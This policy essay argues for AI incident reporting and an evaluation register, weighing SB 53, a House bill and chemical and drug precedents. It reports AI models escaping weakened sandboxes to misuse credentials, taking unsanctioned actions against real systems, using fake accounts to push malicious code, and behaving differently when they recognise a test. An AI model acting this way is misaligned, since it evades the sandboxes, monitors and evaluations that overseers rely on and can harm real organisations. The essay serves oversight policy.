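The House bill would let the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds, and small differences in their wording could decide what developers have to report. A result Anthropic published in November 2026 is a good test of that wording. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, using sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

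### One finding under five triggers

| Trigger | Report Mythos 5 (39%)? | Report Mythos 5.2 (3.1%)? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording like section 8(e) | Yes | Probably | Whether a new model counts as a new product |
| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | No | No | Nobody got hurt, and the test was meant to provoke the behaviour |
| House bill (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Possibly | Possibly | Thresholds that the Commerce Department would set |
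| Control incident under the federal guidance | Probably not | Probably not | Whether taking planted bait is a "significant" action |
| Near miss under the federal guidance | Probably not | Probably not | Whether a staged test put any real control at risk |

A duty worded like section 8(e) would cover information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model poses a substantial risk. That would include the Mythos 5 result, even though the scenarios were artificial. A study that feeds rats a solvent for two years is also artificial, and the EPA tells companies to report such results without first judging how relevant they are to people.

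Mythos 5 had also caused trouble in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

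Mythos 5.2 is a harder case because the EPA exempts studies that only corroborate a known harm, and a developer could argue that everyone already knew Claude models sometimes leave their sandboxes. Whether that argument works depends on whether a new model is more like a new chemical or a new batch of an old one. It is more like a new chemical, because the rate can fall from 39% to 3.1% between versions, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

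The House bill covers dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. The sandbox result fits neither category well, because it concerns a model's tendencies and comes from a staged test. The federal definitions of a control incident and a near miss also fit poorly, because they describe single events, while the 39% figure is a rate across hundreds of staged ones. A reporting system built only around incidents can therefore miss some of the best evidence of how a model will behave.

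Even the rate depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic's newer test, Siren, gives a model a routine software task and leaves something useful, such as a credential or a file, just outside the sandbox. It separately measures how often the model reaches outside and how often it uses what it finds in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. A law that made developers report any model that reached outside its sandbox in more than 10% of scenarios would therefore cover all the newest models, while the same threshold for misuse would cover only Mythos 5 and 5.1.

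A developer could also get under a numerical limit by rewording the test. Some of Siren's instructions give the model broad authority over its machine or tell it to search thoroughly. When Anthropic removed such text, five of the six models reached outside 23 to 26 percentage points less often. The law would have to specify the test's instructions as well, or apply the limit to the worst result under any instructions a customer might plausibly use.

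A trigger modelled on the drug rule would need less arithmetic. A drug company must quickly report any event that is serious and not on the label. AI developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes its tests and risks and could serve as the label. The developer would report any serious behaviour that the card did not mention, or mentioned only in a milder form. Anyone could then check the developer's decision against the card. Developers might write cards that warn vaguely of everything to avoid reporting, so the rule would need the FDA's principle that a general warning doesn't cover a more specific or severe event.

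### What "reasonably supports" could mean for a test result

Unlike a rat in a toxicity study, an AI model may treat a situation as a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during an automated audit and scored each transcript for signs of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the analysis linked such signs to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

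A dangerous model could look safe if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 scenarios, a model recognises 900 as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 100, it misuses outside material 31 times. The overall misuse rate is 3.1%, but the rate in scenarios the model does not recognise as tests is 31%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

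Evaluation awareness can also give a developer an excuse for a bad result. The developer may argue that if the model thought it was in a simulation, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do in a real situation. Claude's four break-ins are a strong counterexample, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real.

A duty to report should therefore treat bad and good results differently. A developer should have to report a bad result even if the model may have suspected a test, just as a chemical company must report tumours in rats. A good result should not cancel an earlier bad one unless the developer can show that it holds when the model does not suspect a test. The developer should also report how often the model showed signs of suspicion, and give the results with and without such signs. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic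 offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Splitting the results would give a regulator something to question, but it would not settle the matter, because the scenarios a model recognizes as tests may just be less well designed.

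The standard can't be so low that companies must report every alarming behaviour. Researchers can provoke almost any model into one with enough effort, and a regulator would learn little from a list of them all. One workable reading would require a report if the behaviour appeared in more than one scenario, and in tasks like those that customers or staff really give the model. Siren's routine software tasks would qualify. A company would not have to report behaviour that appeared only in response to a single prompt no user would write, unless the potential harm was grave enough for even a small chance to matter. The EPA similarly weighs severity against likelihood.

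Dangerous capabilities need a different standard, because they have to be judged by how much help a model could give. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams submitted using Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this result did not cross its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what number would have crossed the threshold. He described such judgements as "a function of vibes". He disagreed with Anthropic's decision on the model's autonomy, partly because the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9.

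The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, regards this as a reason not to rush. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, it objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and biological capability. Under the framework, a federal centre would develop those methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. The institute also noted that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

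Under section 8(e), companies reported thousands of findings without waiting for a regulation to define the terms, but disagreement about what the terms meant left many studies unreported until the amnesty. An AI law could start with imperfect definitions if the regulator published worked examples early and revised them often.

### Announcing evaluations in advance

A developer that reports every bad result can still mislead people by running a test until it gets a good one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations, and the developer will release it if it misbehaves in no more than two of 100 test scenarios. The model has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs ten such tests with fresh scenarios and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result is a pass rises to about 72%.

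Trial registration addresses the same problem in medicine. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to say in advance which tests they will run, or afterwards how often they ran them. Most proposals for AI reporting focus on incidents, so the case for a register of evaluations rests mainly on the comparison with medicine.

An entry in such a register would need to include:

- the version of the model and of the test
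- the number of scenarios, and the instructions the model will receive
- the main measure, such as misuse of outside material
- the result that would stop or delay the release
- the date by which the developer will report what happened

The fourth item would answer Mowshowitz's question about thresholds before anyone had a reason to move them. The last item would show when a result is missing, as do the tables that outsiders compile from ClinicalTrials.gov.

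The duty to register should cover only the evaluations on which a safety decision depends, such as whether to release a model or let it work inside the company with fewer restrictions. A register of every evaluation would be useless, because a drug trial takes months or years but a developer can test a model in an afternoon and may do so many times during training. The developer would have to choose the evaluations for each decision beforehand, and could not later justify the decision with a test it had never registered.

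Repeating a test can also be sensible, because a developer whose model fails ought to retrain it and test it again. The register should allow this but show how many attempts the model needed to pass. A reader could then ask whether the retraining had made the model safer or only taught it to pass that test.

Publishing a drug trial's protocol doesn't affect the patients, but published scenarios from an AI test may end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. The public entry could therefore give only the measure, the threshold and the dates, and the developer could share the scenarios in confidence with an agency or an independent evaluator.

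Siren already has some of the features of a registered test. It uses the same fixed scenarios for every model, and Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment, according to *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Outsiders would notice if the company released a model without a Siren result. But Anthropic designed the test, can change it, and doesn't have to disclose how many versions of a model it has tested.

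Somebody would also have to enforce registration. AI developers can release models without anyone's permission, so they face no gatekeeper comparable to the medical journals. California could come closest to creating one by amending SB 53 to require the summary published with each new model to account for every registered evaluation.

### Near misses and the risk of a flood

Evaluations can't reveal everything a model will do in use, so a developer would also need to report events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries handle such reporting, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and medicines. They distinguish four stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when the flaw meets the outside world. Any event that follows is either a near miss or a harm.

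An incident in outside testing of Mythos 5.1 shows why the earlier stages are worth reporting. A testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but disclosed it for transparency. Although nothing serious came of it, other developers may have the same kind of weakness in their sandboxes, and they can fix it only if they know about it.

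Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies to account, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that AI may need separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to technicians.

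They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. Aviation does this well, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reached the agency's systems. Most of those reports came through one central channel. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of reports, but they added details to another 7% that others had already filed. An AI equivalent would take reports from outside evaluators, customers and victims of incidents as well as from developers. The UK institute was the first to publish Mythos 5's behaviour in its tests, and Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its servers.

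Voluntary collections of incident reports aren't enough on their own. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argues that existing databases of AI incidents rely mainly on press reports, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents. Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Eight of the nine industries they studied have official or other reporting systems besides independent databases.

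Collecting more reports creates a risk that nobody will read them. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every serious incident it found. If a law required developers to report everything that looked suspicious, the recipient would struggle far more than the FDA's cancer office did with its urgent trial reports.

A better rule would require a full report on each serious event and a periodic count of the minor ones. The FDA did something similar with medical devices, and the idea was sound, but the agency hid the counts from the public. For AI, the counts would have to be public from the start, and the developer would have to send a full report if a minor event became much more common or appeared in a new form.

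Reports in a common format would be easier to compare. In each one, the developer should state which model was involved, whether its usual safeguards were on, what instructions it had, whether the affected system was real, who noticed the problem, and how long detection took. Without the detection time, an agency couldn't tell a careful developer from one that rarely checks its records.

The models themselves might supply some of the reports. In Siren, Anthropic gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting them or giving up on the task. The tool cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. A developer that logged these reports would learn of hazards before anything went wrong, but would still need other checks for models that did not use the tool.

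McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to start with security incidents. His advice carries weight because he draws on years of running the public AI Incident Database. Starting there would be manageable, since companies already have staff and procedures for security breaches. But it would leave out the sandbox finding and most other misalignment found in tests.

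### Reporting in two tiers

Publishing a dangerous capability can make an AI model more dangerous, because a detailed account of how the model helped with a weapon or an attack may help someone repeat it. This is the biggest difference between AI and the older systems, since publishing a chemical's hazards doesn't make the chemical more toxic. A developer can therefore have a good reason to keep part of a finding from the public.

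Suppose a developer's model finds a weakness in the cryptography that protects payments and private messages. If the developer publishes the details immediately, criminals can use them before banks replace the vulnerable software. If it tells nobody, banks have no reason to hurry to replace the software, and someone else may find the same weakness.

Under a two-tier rule, the developer would give the full finding to a government agency, and the public would learn only which kind of encryption to replace and how soon. People who run computer systems would get the advice they need without the details an attacker would want, although attackers could still get a hint of where to look from the advice.

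Reporting would have to be compulsory, because a less cooperative developer could otherwise keep quiet. Outsiders couldn't check whether the threat was as limited as the developer claimed, so the agency would need independent cryptographers with access to the details.

Reports of weaknesses in encryption should go to both the NSA and a civilian agency. The NSA has the expertise to judge them, but it breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would want.

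A law could divide a report as follows.

| Part of the report | Agency | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is involved, and the general kind of hazard | Immediately | Within weeks |
| How often the behaviour occurred, and in how many tests | Immediately | Within weeks, unless it would help an attacker |
| What users or other companies should do | Immediately | As soon as the advice is ready |
| Prompts, attack methods and unrepaired flaws | In a secure system, to named staff | After a repair, or never if no repair is possible |

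Most misalignment findings could be almost entirely public. Knowing that Mythos 5 left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios doesn't help anyone build a weapon. For capabilities, the method is usually more sensitive than the score, and developers often publish the score themselves because customers will pay for the capability. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2, it reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

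The confidential tier would tend to grow unless the law limited it. Secrecy spread this way with section 8(e) notices and the FDA's device reports, and SB 53 keeps every incident report out of the public record from the start. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* explains what it redacts, which is better than no explanation, but the company decides what to redact. A stronger rule would require the developer to justify each redaction to the agency, and the redaction would expire after a fixed period unless the agency renewed it.

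Developers already share some sensitive findings with one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but it is unclear how much they use it. Such an agreement can help competitors warn one another quickly, but the public would not learn of the warnings through it.

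### What the proposals disagree about

The debate is mainly about how much reporting should be compulsory and whether anyone should check it; few people in it oppose all reporting.

In an early proposal, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argued that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. Two of the group worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The proposal also covers risks that have not yet hurt anyone, because the group wanted to make new risks visible, including to the developers themselves.

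The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants narrower rules. It distinguishes information sharing (the continuing exchange of knowledge) from incident reporting (formal notice to an authority) and incident response (what people do in an emergency). It warns that a mechanism that mixes up the three may be too broad to act on. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes the same distinctions.

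The distinctions are useful, but they leave reporting voluntary for the findings that matter most here. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, a developer may informally brief the government on a new capability or on early results from its own attempts to break a model, and the two sides decide together what is useful to share. DuPont had a similar freedom when it wrote to the EPA about PFOA in 1990, and it did not mention that the chemical was in tap water.

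*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes a middle position, defending California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government some means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort the reports it receives. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, so California's early choices may spread.

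*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The concealments described earlier came to light in much the same way, often after years. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on employees' disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but it will cover only what employees chose to report.

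The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would supplement incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power for the government, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. It would also override some state law. Audits are the most promising addition, because an auditor who could compare a developer's reports with a sample of its transcripts might find unreported cases without waiting for a lawsuit.

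Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. The EPA estimates that a section 8(e) notice takes about 50 hours. If an AI report took as long, a developer that sent 50 a year would need one or two extra employees. Trade secrecy deserves more attention, since a report may reveal how a company trains or tests its models. TSCA handles this reasonably by protecting the details of the manufacturing process but not the evidence of harm.

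Liability is a more serious objection. California quoted OpenAI's own publications when it sued the company, and other developers will have noticed. A law could adopt the drug rule's principle that a report is not an admission of fault, and could stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as the only basis for a fine. It should not protect the reported conduct, or a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it. Even with these protections, some companies might avoid tests that could produce bad results, so the law would also have to require a minimum set of evaluations.

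### Who would read the reports

An agency that receives reports about AI would need enough staff to screen them. Screening a year's Section 8(e) notices should take only two or three EPA employees, yet the agency built up a backlog of more than 3,000 notices.

AI reports would take longer to assess. If ten developers each sent 50 reports a year, and an expert needed 40 hours per report to read the transcripts and repeat the main test, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. An agency could afford this, but it would also need people who could demand a repair or warn other companies, and enough computing power and access to the models to check a developer's account.

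Cal OES, which receives reports under SB 53, mainly prepares for emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. It is well placed to receive warnings of imminent danger, but less obviously suited to judging whether evaluation awareness has distorted a test. The Commerce Department, which would receive reports under the House bill, has more relevant expertise at NIST. The UK AI Security Institute is a better example to follow than either, because its staff test AI models themselves. They found Mythos 5's misconduct in their own transcripts and published a report on it without waiting for the developer to decide whether it was reportable.

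AI could do some of the reading, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for break-ins. An agency would be unwise to use a developer's own model to screen reports about that developer, so it would need models from several companies, as well as people to check a sample.

Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An agency that hires from such a small pool will get staff who understand the reports, but some will have worked for the companies that submit them, or will hope to. The agency should at least bar staff from handling reports from a recent employer.
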